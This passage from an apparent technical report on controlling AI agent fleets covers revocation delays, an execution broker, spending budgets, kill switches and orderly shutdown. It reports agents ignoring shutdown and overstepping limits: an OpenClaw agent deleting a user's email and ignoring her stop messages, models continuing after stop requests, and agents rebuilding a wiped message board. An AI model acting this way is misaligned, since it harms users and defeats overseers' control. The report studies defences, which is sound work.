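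4. Credentials that the control plane has already issued expire. This matters when the target system accepts a credential without asking whether it is still valid.

In the worst case, these waits add up. Suppose the control plane takes 1 second to accept an order, a regional server polls it every 5 seconds, and a gateway stores the regional server's answers for another 5. The gateway may then accept a revoked grant for up to 11 seconds. If the gateway instead polls the control plane directly every 5 seconds and always uses the latest answer, there is only one 5-second wait, and the total falls to 6 seconds. Credentials that remain valid at the target can add much more time.

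Suppose the gateways in the example use a 5-second cache and all other delays are negligible. If the operator revokes one agent's grant, that agent can complete up to 5 more actions, or 50 if it is looping at ten a second. If the operator revokes the whole fleet, the agents can complete up to 10,000 more actions. On average, they would complete about half these maximums. Control Room's maximum of 35 seconds would allow the fleet up to 70,000 actions at the same rate.

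Online checks would end all of this at the next request, but they would require 2,000 lookups a second. Storing the replies for 5 seconds reduces that number by an amount that depends on how requests reach the gateways. If each agent always uses the same replica, the fleet needs one lookup per agent every 5 seconds, or 400 a second. If a load balancer spreads requests at random, an agent reaches any given replica only once every 20 seconds on average. The stored reply has usually expired by then, so the replicas still make roughly 1,600 lookups a second between them, only about a fifth fewer than without storage. In either case, the operator accepts a delay of up to 5 seconds.

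Twenty replicas that each poll one epoch every 5 seconds make 4 requests a second, however the traffic is routed. But if all 2,000 agents share that epoch, raising it to stop one agent also cancels the grants of the other 1,999, which then all need new grants at about the same time. It is better to keep a separate epoch for each agent, task or team, plus one for the whole fleet. Each poll can return every epoch that has changed, so the number of polls stays the same.

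### The Sovereign Execution Broker

In June 2026, *Sovereign Execution Broker* reported measurements of a working prototype of its broker, which changes cloud infrastructure on behalf of agents, for example by opening a firewall port.

A separate admission service examines the change that the agent proposes before the broker is involved. If the service approves the change, it signs a certificate that specifies the operation, target, parameters, validity period, policy version, current revocation epoch and a single-use number. The certificate also records the relevant state of the infrastructure at the time. When the agent's software requests execution, the broker makes eight checks.

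| Check | The broker refuses if |
|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service did not sign the certificate |
| Match | The operation, target or parameters differ from the approved ones |
| Time | The certificate is outside its validity period |
| Policy | The policy version has changed since approval |
| Revocation | The current epoch differs from the one in the certificate |
| Drift | The target has changed by more than the policy allows |
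| Replay | An earlier request has already used the single-use number |
| Scope | Neither the platform nor a mandatory proxy can enforce every limit |

If all the checks pass, the broker reserves the single-use number in a database, creates a credential for this one change, makes the change and signs a record of the outcome. The number stays used even if the attempt fails, unless crash recovery can prove that the broker never attempted the change. While the number stays used, the agent has to go back to the admission service to retry. This requirement prevents a retry from making the same change twice.

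The scope check covers limits that cloud permissions can't express. Suppose a certificate allows an agent to open port 443 to one range of internal addresses. AWS can limit the credential to changing one firewall group, but may not be able to limit it to that port and address range, so the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the port and addresses against the certificate. If no such proxy exists, the broker refuses to create a credential.

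Because the epoch check requires the two values to be equal, a replica that still has epoch 41 stored just after a revocation will accept old certificates and refuse valid new ones issued under epoch 42 until its next poll. Refusing the new ones errs on the safe side, though a replica could avoid this by fetching the current epoch whenever it receives a certificate with a newer epoch than its own. The paper describes one global epoch, so raising it cancels every pending certificate in the organisation.

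#### Measured revocation delay

The prototype ran as three replicas in an AWS region, each polling the revocation service every 5 seconds. With certificates queued for execution, the experiment raised the epoch and measured the time until the broker rejected every request. The mean was 2.6 seconds and the maximum was 5.2 seconds.

These results are close to those expected from a single replica polling every 5 seconds. If the order arrives at a random moment in that interval, the average wait is 2.5 seconds and the longest is 5, plus a little for the network. For three replicas polling at independent times, the formula used for Control Room's engines gives an average of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 seconds. The measured mean fits better if the replicas polled together or the test reached only one of them. For the twenty gateways in the example, the formula gives about 4.8 seconds.

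The measurement also stops at the broker. AWS credentials in this design last at least 900 seconds, the shortest lifetime AWS allows. Raising the epoch doesn't cancel credentials the broker has already created, so if it creates one just before it learns of the new epoch, AWS may accept that credential for another 900 seconds. The maximum revocation delay for AWS, as defined here, is therefore about 905 seconds, not 5.2.

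In normal operation the agent can't exploit this, since the proxy holds the credential. If the credential leaks or someone compromises the proxy, an attacker could change only the firewall group named in the credential, but might open any port on it, because the proxy enforces the port limit. A further AWS rule that accepts the credential only from the broker's own network would block most such attempts. An operator can also attach a policy to the AWS role that denies all sessions issued before a given time, which works much like an epoch at the target. The paper does not test this.

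For Kubernetes, the paper reports credentials that last 60 seconds, which would keep the corresponding maximum to about 65 seconds. The 60-second figure needs checking, because standard Kubernetes rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes.

#### Latency and throughput

The authors timed 5,000 requests for each configuration, using live AWS and Kubernetes services.

| | Kubernetes | AWS |
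|---|---|---|
| Added latency, median | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Added latency, 99th percentile | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
| Of the median: checking the target's current state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Of the median: creating the credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Peak throughput | 820 requests a second | 240 requests a second |

The revocation check accounts for almost none of this overhead. Removing it saved 0.1 milliseconds on either platform, because the broker usually only compares two numbers in memory. When the broker had to fetch the epoch from the revocation service, the check took 2.4 milliseconds. Fetching the epoch every time would add less than 2% to the median overhead for AWS and about 9% for Kubernetes, but would remove nearly all of the polling delay. This seems worthwhile for occasional, high-risk changes. The main reasons to poll instead are the load that fresh checks would put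 on the revocation service and what happens when that service is slow or down.

The latency tests sent one request at a time, so they don't measure queueing. The throughput test gives some indication of its effect. The Kubernetes version peaked at 820 requests a second with 80 parallel threads. If each thread waited for a reply before sending its next request, the average request took 80/820 of a second, or about 98 milliseconds. That is more than three times the median overhead measured with one request at a time, and more than twice the 40.7 milliseconds that the paper estimates for the whole operation.

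Adding brokers might not raise the peak much. The main limit for Kubernetes was how fast the shared database could commit transactions, and for AWS it was the cloud provider, which began rejecting credential requests. The example fleet's 2,000 checked actions a second would exceed both limits. The paper recommends the broker for infrequent, high-risk changes, and its results support that use better than sending every action through it.

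The text and the tables give different AWS results. Creating a credential takes 105.2 milliseconds in the text but 46.7 in the tables, and the total overhead is 195 milliseconds in the conclusion but 136.9 in the tables. Both gaps are about 58 milliseconds, so the higher numbers probably come from a single earlier run with slower credential creation. The tables are more reliable because the entries in the breakdown table add up to 136.9.

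#### Tests with attacks and faults

The researchers also ran 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including forged, altered, reused and revoked certificates. The broker blocked every unauthorised change. This is good evidence that the checks work as written, but the researchers designed the cases themselves and did not have an attacker look freely for routes they had missed. The result also depends on AWS and Kubernetes refusing changes from everyone except the broker and separate break-glass accounts.

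The checks can also block legitimate work. With no tolerance for drift, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload with background changes. Even an edit to a firewall group's description could cause a refusal.

In one scenario, the test harness cut the broker off from the revocation service. The stored epoch expired after 5 seconds, and the broker then refused every request. So even a replica that never receives a revocation can't keep accepting old certificates indefinitely. This failure and the database crashes were simulated to avoid disrupting live infrastructure. A complete disconnection is also an easy case, because the broker gets no answer at all. The tests did not cover an overloaded revocation service, which might still answer some polls late.

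## Budgets enforced outside the agent

A grant limits what an agent may do but not how many times it may do it, so the agent also needs a budget to limit the total. Suppose the refund agent may refund up to €50 on any order. If it loops at ten refunds a second and the shop has enough orders, it can pay out €1.8 million in an hour without exceeding its grant.

### What to count

| Budget | What it limits | What it misses |
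|---|---|---|
| Money | The bill for model calls and paid tools | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting files |
| Tokens | Use of the model | Price differences between models; actions that need no model |
| Tool calls | Actions in one task | A single very harmful call |
| Changes per hour | The speed of a runaway loop | Slow damage over several days |
| Running time | Tasks that never finish | A fast loop that ends in time |
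| Sub-agents | Agents working in parallel | What each of them does |

A step limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit because it doesn't limit the cost of each step. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested agent frameworks that limit the number of steps against a spending cap of about half a cent. With the wordiest model, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap. Operators can combine several limits. *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the documentation for the widely used model gateway LiteLLM, gives an example that caps an agent's session at 25 iterations and $5. LiteLLM also allows a daily and a monthly limit on the same key, so that one day's spending can't use up the whole month's budget.

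Limiting changes per hour requires a different kind of counter. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists among its threats runaway repairs, in which an agent keeps restarting or rescaling a service. A common remedy is a *token bucket*, which holds permits (unrelated to a model's tokens). Each action uses one permit, and the bucket refills at a steady rate. With a capacity of b permits and a refill rate of r per second, an agent can take at most b + rt actions in t seconds. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, gives untrusted agents a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of 5 per second.

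In the earlier example, 56 agents looping at ten requests a second used up the gateways' spare capacity. Under Microsoft's limit, the agents would empty their buckets in two seconds and then be held to a combined 280 actions a second. Total accepted demand would fall from 2,504 to 2,224 requests a second, within the gateways' capacity of 2,500. But the gateways would still receive the excess requests, so the limit helps only if rejecting a request takes much less work than checking it.

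An operator can't rely on an agent to keep any of these counts. A hijacked agent can ignore its limit, and even a well-behaved one sees only part of the usage. The harness may retry failed calls or make extra calls to summarise a long conversation, and other copies of the agent may use the same account. In one case that Khan collected, a component that observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single model call.

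Khan's catalogue contains 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. In one, a user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across many projects but doesn't measure how common they are.

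A per-agent counter also needs an identity that the agent can't choose. Microsoft's sample web component reads the agent's name from a request header. If nothing else verifies that name, an agent whose bucket runs out could get a full one by inventing a new name.

### Alerts and hard limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification when monthly spending reaches a chosen amount, but requests continue. A hard limit makes the affected requests fail with a 429 error until the next monthly cycle, or until someone raises or removes the limit.

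OpenAI's *Changelog* dates hard limits to 22 July 2026. An undated forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes an earlier monthly budget that sent alerts but let requests through. Budgets set under the old system may therefore not block requests, and are worth checking.

OpenAI warns that even a hard limit is not enforced instantly and that recorded spending can slightly exceed it, but gives no figure for the delay or the excess. Both depend on how many calls are running and how quickly the meter records their cost.

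### How simultaneous calls exceed a limit

The simplest budget check compares recorded spending with the limit before each call. If spending is below the limit, the call goes ahead, and the system adds the call's cost to the record when the call finishes. If calls run one at a time, spending can exceed the limit by at most the cost of one call.

Suppose 2,000 agents share a limit of $1,000, and each model call costs up to 50 cents. If all 2,000 agents check at once when recorded spending is $999.99, all their calls go ahead because spending is still below the limit. Those calls can cost another $1,000, for a total of $1,999.99.

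In general, let L be the limit, c the maximum cost of a call, and n the number of calls in flight just after the last one is allowed. Recorded spending was still below L when that call passed the check, and the calls in flight can add at most nc. Therefore:

- final spending < L + nc

Adding the new call's own cost to the check barely helps. When spending is at $999.50, each of the 2,000 agents could calculate that one more 50-cent call would bring it to exactly $1,000, and all of them would go ahead. The check also has to include the cost of other agents' unfinished calls.

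Delayed metering makes the overshoot larger. Suppose each call takes 10 seconds, every agent starts a new call as soon as the last one ends, and the meter records each cost 60 seconds late. About 200 calls finish every second, so 12,000 finished calls may be missing from the meter when the last call passes the check. They can add $6,000. With the $1,000 for calls in flight, final spending could approach $8,000. If calls take w seconds and the meter is d seconds late, the bound becomes:

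- final spending < L + nc(1 + d/w)

In a forum post entitled *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a user claims a much larger relative overshoot in practice. The user was running an automated agent on an OpenAI account and blamed a delay in the billing system. The claim is unverified, and it concerns a prepaid balance, not the newer hard limits. The user also reports that the API was returning quota errors at the time, which a billing delay alone wouldn't explain.

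### Reserve first, settle later

The remedy is to set aside the maximum cost before each call, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. The gateway keeps two totals, the money spent and the money reserved, and processes each call as follows:

1. Calculate the maximum cost from the size of the input, the longest output allowed and the model's prices.
2. In one atomic operation, which no other request can interrupt, check that spent + reserved + maximum cost is no more than the limit. If so, add the maximum cost to the reserved total. Otherwise, refuse the call.
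3. Make the call with that output limit.
4. When the call ends, remove its reservation and add its actual cost to the spent total, again atomically. This releases the difference for other calls.
5. If a reservation outlasts the longest possible call, treat it as abandoned and close it.

The gateway never lets the total of spent and reserved money exceed the limit, so final spending stays within the limit as long as no call costs more than its reservation. In the example, the first 2,000 calls reserve the full $1,000, and the gateway refuses the next one. If the calls actually cost 10 cents each, settling them leaves $200 spent and $800 available. The next round can include 1,600 simultaneous calls, and the one after that 1,280.

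If the gateway crashes after the model provider accepts a call, releasing the money reserved for the call would let agents spend it twice. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, releases a reservation only if it is certain that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and the runtime has no better measurement, it charges the maximum. An operator can correct that charge later from the provider's bill.

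LiteLLM reserves money in this way by default. According to its documentation, operators can turn the feature off temporarily if old reservations get stuck and cause false budget errors, but simultaneous requests can then exceed the budget. It would be safer to let reservations expire and charge the maximum for them, because a crash could then waste some of the budget but couldn't cause an overshoot.

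On a retry loop capped at 2 cents, all five existing tools that Khan tested overspent in each of 30 runs, while Khan's reservation system never did. LiteLLM was one of the five, and its result may not apply to the current version. In another test, sub-agents sharing a counter overspent in all 30 runs when there was no lock to make the check and the update atomic. With a lock, an ordinary counter kept them within the limit every time. Khan notes that repeated runs at the same settings can be nearly identical, so 30 out of 30 shows that the fault is reproducible, not how often it would happen in practice.

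#### What the guarantee costs

Reserving the maximum ties up money that most calls won't use. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. In the example, the remaining $100 would pay for 1,000 typical calls, but only 200 can run at once. The other agents have to wait, and they add load to the gateway if they retry immediately. An adaptive estimate lowered Khan's median reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds to each call.

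The guarantee also fails if the maximum is wrong. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and Khan reports that providers may bill for this reasoning beyond the output limit the caller sets, so operators should check what each provider's limit covers. Batch jobs cause a similar problem. A LiteLLM batch request contains only a reference to a file of prompts, so the gateway can't price the work in advance and records the cost only when the batch finishes.

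Missing usage reports can also cause errors. A provider may omit the final token count when the caller cancels a response halfway through. Counting the full reservation as used in that case keeps the total within the limit.

### Dividing a budget

Every reservation and every settlement must update a central counter. That counter can be a bottleneck, as the shared database was in the Sovereign Execution Broker's Kubernetes tests.

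The central counter can instead give each gateway a local allowance. Suppose a job has a budget of 1 million actions, and each of the twenty gateways draws 500 at a time. The counter deducts all 500 when it hands them out, and the gateway tracks their use in its own memory. For the example fleet, the central load falls from 2,000 updates a second (one per action) to 4.

Allowances make the limit less precise, because when the central budget runs out, one gateway may have to refuse an action while others still hold unused allowances. Nearly 10,000 actions, or 1% of the budget, could go unused. With g gateways, allowances of size a and r actions a second, the central counter handles r/a updates a second and up to about ga actions may go unused. Allowances of 50 would reduce the waste to about 1,000 actions but raise the load to 40 updates a second. A gateway could draw large allowances at first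 and smaller ones as the budget runs low. If the budget is in money, each allowance must also cover the maximum cost of the calls that the gateway has in flight.

Local allowances can't cause an overshoot, but they delay the effect of a budget cut. If the operator cuts the budget to zero, the gateways may still allow the 10,000 actions they hold, which is about five seconds of traffic. An expiry time on each allowance, like a lease, limits how long a gateway with little traffic can keep its share.

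Another approach is to let every gateway count locally against the full limit and combine the totals frequently. LiteLLM does this for rate limits, synchronising every hundredth of a second through Redis, a shared data store. In its own test, with 100 requests a second across three gateways, the count was off by at most 10 requests. But if Redis is down, each gateway by default enforces the full limit alone, so twenty gateways could allow up to twenty times the intended rate.

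Sub-agents need a similar division. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, a parent's budget shrinks by whatever it gives to a child, so the two can't spend the same money. The arithmetic still needs checking, because version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, and a parent with $10 could give a child -$5 and end up with $15. The developers fixed this in the next version, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out.

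*Agent libOS* instead charges each action to the agent and every agent above it. Children can then share their parent's budget without fixed portions, but each charge requires several updates. Neither method by itself limits the number of sub-agents. Each new sub-agent can add another unfinished call, so a system that checks only recorded spending can exceed the budget by more as the number of sub-agents grows.

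### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, gives the details in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

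Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Knight updated the router's code, a technician missed one of eight servers, leaving the old code on it. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and had not retested the old code. On the day of the failure, another system detected that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

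In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales (sales of shares the seller doesn't own).

The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, and at that rate they would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight also had position limits for some trading groups, but these ignored outstanding orders, which is the same mistake as setting a budget that ignores model calls in flight.

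Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails about the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the start of trading but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. An attempted repair then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there as well.

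No AI was involved, and the order doesn't establish how much an automatic block would have saved. The account also held positions from other sources, so blocking it might have interrupted legitimate trades. But Knight already knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' market access.

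### Keeping stop and revoke off the budget

Stop and revoke commands must not draw on the budget they enforce. If a stop command counts as one of the agent's actions, the gateway will refuse it once the agent has used up its budget. Microsoft's toolkit has a global bucket of permits as well as one for each agent, so looping agents could also exhaust the global bucket and block any stop request that needed a permit from it. Microsoft's kill switch is a separate component from its rate limiter, and Redpanda's documentation, *Control & Govern*, also lists the two controls separately. Exempting stop commands from the budget doesn't guarantee them processing capacity, so operators have to reserve that separately.

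Suppose a monitoring system uses an OpenAI model to decide whether to stop an agent. OpenAI's organisation-wide spending limit covers every project, so a runaway agent in one project can use up the budget that the monitor needs in another. The monitor should use an account outside that limit, and the operator should have a way to stop the agent without calling a model.

Cleaning up after a stop may also require actions. Microsoft's kill switch reverses unfinished steps in a multi-step task, and an exhausted action budget could block those reversals. The reversals therefore need a separate budget, which must still be limited because a faulty reversal can loop too.

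Exhausting an agent's budget also does not reliably stop it. Calls already in flight continue, and LiteLLM skips its budget checks for models the operator has marked as free, so an agent may be able to switch to one of those. Many budgets reset on a schedule, so a runaway agent that hits its monthly limit on the 31st can start again on the 1st unless someone has separately stopped it.

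## What a stop command has to stop

Calls in flight can keep running after a stop command, just as they can after a budget runs out. People use "stop" for at least six operations, each of which leaves something running.

| Operation | What it halts | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The step that is waiting | Parallel steps, running tool calls, sub-agents; every grant stays valid |
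| Refuse new model calls | Further decisions by the model | The harness, scripts it has started, scheduled jobs |
| Revoke grants | Later requests that an enforcement point checks | Model calls and their cost; requests already accepted |
| Cut the network | Traffic to and from the agent's machine | Local programs; jobs already handed to other systems |
| End the process | The harness and its loop | Background processes, remote tasks, sub-agents on other machines |
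| Drain to a safe state | New work at once, current work at a safe point | Current work until it reaches that point |

Closing the agent's window may do none of these. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a background service owns each session, so the agent keeps running after the user disconnects. Ending a process may not stop everything either. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, lists Claude and Gemini as leaving background processes behind.

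Some products combine several operations. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, CrowdStrike's kill switch ends the agent's process, prevents a restart and cuts off its access to the company network. This covers the agent's own machine well, but a job the agent has already submitted to an outside cloud service keeps running.

The effect of a cancel command can depend on the job's state. The analytics company Omni's *Cancel AI job* command stops a queued job immediately and a running job after its current iteration, but it can't cancel a job that is delivering its results. It also returns "success" for a job that had already finished, so an operator has to check the job's state as well as the reply.

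### Pauses and cancellations that leak

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested pause, cancel and timeout in six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small workflows with no model. Each tool logged its action at the moment it took effect, so the log showed whether anything happened during a pause or after a cancellation. All six frameworks let some actions take effect that should have been stopped.

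Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, and in all five the pause held back only the branch awaiting approval. Suppose a model requests two tool calls at once, a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If a manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been sent an email promising it.

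Cancellation failed for a different reason. A framework often runs a tool in a separate thread and waits for the result. Cancelling ends the wait and shows the operator a cancelled run, but the thread still completes the action. Several frameworks had the same flaw with timeouts. One rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't cancel, which at least avoids a false assurance. LangGraph also had a problem with resuming. It reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action taken before the pause happened twice.

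How often this matters depends on the task. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action during a pause. A leak followed every time the model produced the risky combination of parallel calls. But in more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem arose only when injected text provoked it.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds actions during a pause and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. The gate added about a millisecond to each write and admitted about 12,000 actions a second while keeping durable records, more than enough for the example fleet's 2,000. Like any enforcement point, it does not affect actions that bypass it.

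### A stop request in the chat

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can direct through a messaging app. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her email.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, though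 its summary is AI-generated. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

Yue blamed *compaction*, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Her real inbox was much larger than her test inbox, and the instruction to wait disappeared when the harness compacted the conversation. This explains why the deletions began but not why the agent did not act on her later messages, which were new. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its task, or the model may have received them and carried on.

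A stop request sent as a chat message is part of the data plane. The model receives it as more text, and it takes effect only if the model then ends the loop. Any command already running continues in the meantime. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests and found that compliance varies by model and setting, and that some models carry on even after verifying that the request is genuine.

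A harness can do better by recognising a stop word and ending the loop before the text reaches the model. The user can still type the command into the same chat box, but ordinary code carries it out.

### Abrupt and controlled stops

Engineers have long had to decide how suddenly a machine should stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which have rough equivalents for agents.

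| Category | On a machine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | End the process and cut the network immediately |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Drain to a safe state, then revoke all grants and end the process |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Pause, with grants still valid |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 1 exists because cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous. For example, a heavy grinding wheel coasts for some time without power, but a powered motor can brake it.

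Stopping a database migration halfway causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent has started a tool that converts a million customer records to a new layout at 5,000 a second, in batches of 10,000 that the database either completes or undoes. A stop arrives after 121 seconds, with 605,000 records converted. If the operator kills the tool, the database undoes the partial batch, leaving 600,000 records in the new layout and 400,000 in the old one. A shop program that can read only one layout then fails for many customers until someone repairs the data. A controlled stop could finish the migration in another 79 seconds or reverse it in about 121. If the program can read both layouts, the tool needs only one more second to complete its batch and record its position.

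The migration tool should carry out the drain rather than the agent, since a hijacked agent could use the extra time for something else. The drain also needs a deadline, after which the operator forces an abrupt stop. When Kubernetes removes a container, it signals the program to exit and, by default, kills it after 30 seconds if it is still running. That default would cut off this migration well before it finished, so someone has to set the deadline for each kind of job in advance.

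Draining can do more harm than interrupting. If continuing does h of harm a second, draining takes D seconds and repairing an interrupted job costs R, an abrupt stop is better when hD > R. The looping refund agent in the earlier example pays out €500 a second, so another 79 seconds would cost €39,500. Stopping it abruptly might leave a few refunds for staff to check by hand.

The cause of the stop matters too. If an attacker ordered the migration, finishing it completes the attack. The security company Check Point, as reported by ETN, recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. It says a much more common problem is agents that pursue their assigned task too single-mindedly, and for these it proposes blocking the dangerous action and offering a safe alternative. It also warns that people bypass controls that interrupt work too readily. Check Point sells security products,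 and its supporting results come from its own research experiments, but distinguishing the two cases is useful when setting rules for automatic stops.

### The orderly stop

Two papers from 2026 set out most of what a complete stop requires. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a pattern called coordinated shutdown, in which the environment records everything an agent starts and a controller uses those records to stop it all. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a more formal protocol for making sure that withdrawn permissions can't cause any further action. Combining them gives roughly this procedure:

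1. Freeze new work. The orchestrator starts no more tasks or agents for the affected group, and the control plane issues it no more grants.
2. Revoke. The control plane raises the group's revocation epoch. Any tool that has to finish or reverse a job gets a narrow grant of its own, with a deadline.
3. Cancel running calls, except those that need to drain.
4. Find whatever the agents have set in motion, including sub-agents, scheduled jobs, queued messages and background processes, and stop those as well.
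5. Set a fence at each target system, so that it refuses writes that arrive late.
6. Check for remaining activity.

Freezing comes first because most of the harmful actions may not have been requested yet. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that spread when one agent's bad output reaches others. When the alert fired, a stop could still have prevented 76 harmful actions, only one of which the system had already issued. Emptying the queue would have caught that one but missed the other 75, which came from work that had not yet run.

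Lu identifies an exception to stopping the agent as early as possible. A program may start a task when the agent's regular signal stops arriving, so stopping the agent would trigger the task. The controller has to disable the trigger first. If a service depends on the agent and must stay up, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

#### Sub-agents and shared agents

Sub-agents can keep running after their supervising agent is terminated. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes recursive shutdown, which stops an agent's sub-agents, their sub-agents and so on. It also proposes time-limited lifespans and caps on the number of agents. If every agent starts three others, the original agent has 120 descendants after four generations, and one missing record can hide a whole branch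 from the shutdown. A limited lifespan, like an unrenewed lease, eventually ends any agents missing from the records.

*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that can extend themselves, retires the deepest sub-agents first and deletes each one's grants. This order avoids orphaned sub-agents, but parents stay alive while their children stop, so a parent could start replacements unless the freeze is already in force.

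Recursive shutdown can also stop too much. Suppose two workflows share a translation agent, and the operator stops one of them. Working down that workflow's tree would shut the agent down for both. *VERA* (2026) proposes a more exact rule for revocation. It treats delegations as links in a graph and, when an operator removes a link, revokes only the agents that no longer have any valid route back to an original source of authority. If G is the graph and e the removed link, those agents are:

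- reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The translation agent survives because it still has a route through the other workflow. If any of its unfinished jobs for the stopped workflow are to continue, Zhu and Wang require each one to be moved explicitly to the surviving authority. Otherwise, the agent could keep carrying out the stopped workflow's orders under permissions meant for the other workflow.

A fault can spread outside the delegation tree because agents also read each other's output. Zhan and colleagues tested a smart-home assistant that read a corrupted device schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 bad lamp commands. Stopping the assistant's whole team prevented them all but left users without an assistant. Airlock traces which tasks have read the bad data and halts only those. In this late-alert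 test, its default setting did no better than stopping the team, because the bad data had spread through the assistant's shared memory.

Tracing helped in tests with more unaffected work to save. There, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of that work than the other controls that let no harmful action through. These results assume that the alert correctly identifies where the fault began and that the agents don't try to evade the tracing.

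Agents can also act as a group without a supervisor. Zhan and colleagues recount that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had earlier halted the experiments and wiped the agents' shared message board, but newly started agents built another within two days. Stopping one agent would have left more than a thousand running, so the stop service has to accept a group as its target and block new members from joining.

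No stop service reaches every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has unilateral control only where it governs all the agents involved. If an operator's agent has passed a sub-task to a supplier's agent, the operator can revoke the supplier's agent's access and ask the supplier to stop it, but can't end its process.

#### Fencing off late writes

A request can pass every check and then wait in a queue or on a slow network until after the stop. If it has already left the gateway, raising the epoch there won't stop it, so the target has to refuse it.

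A *fencing token* makes this possible. It is a number that rises each time the control plane gives a new holder control of a resource. The holder sends its number with every write, and the resource stores the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower number. Suppose the refund agent holds number 33 for the orders table, and one of its writes is delayed. The operator stops the agent and gives a repair tool number 34. Once the repair tool has written to the table, the delayed write fails because 33 is less than 34.

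After a stop there may be no repair tool, and if nothing else has written with number 34, the table's highest number is still 33 and the late write succeeds. So the stop procedure itself has to deliver the new minimum to every target. Each target must also check the number and make the change in one atomic operation, as a budget counter does. Any job still draining needs the new number, or the fence will block it too.

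Zhu and Wang tested a similar fence, based on epochs, against an action that an agent had scheduled before the stop. The target accepted the late action in both runs that only sent a cancellation, and in one that withdrew the authority at its source without fencing the target. It rejected the action in both runs with a fence, and in separate tests with a restart and with an outdated process. The suite's 17 cases involved no real service provider, so they are good evidence for the logic but don't show how many commercial services could support such a fence.

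Many of the systems that agents use, such as ordinary mail servers, don't check fencing tokens. The gateway that holds the credentials is the last place to refuse a request to these systems, and a stop command can't affect requests the gateway has already forwarded.

#### Checking that everything has stopped

An agent's work can continue even after the operator has a cancellation reply, a revoked token and an exited process, any of which operators are likely to treat as proof that the agent has stopped. In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent put a message in a durable queue and reserved something with an outside provider before the stop. Another worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

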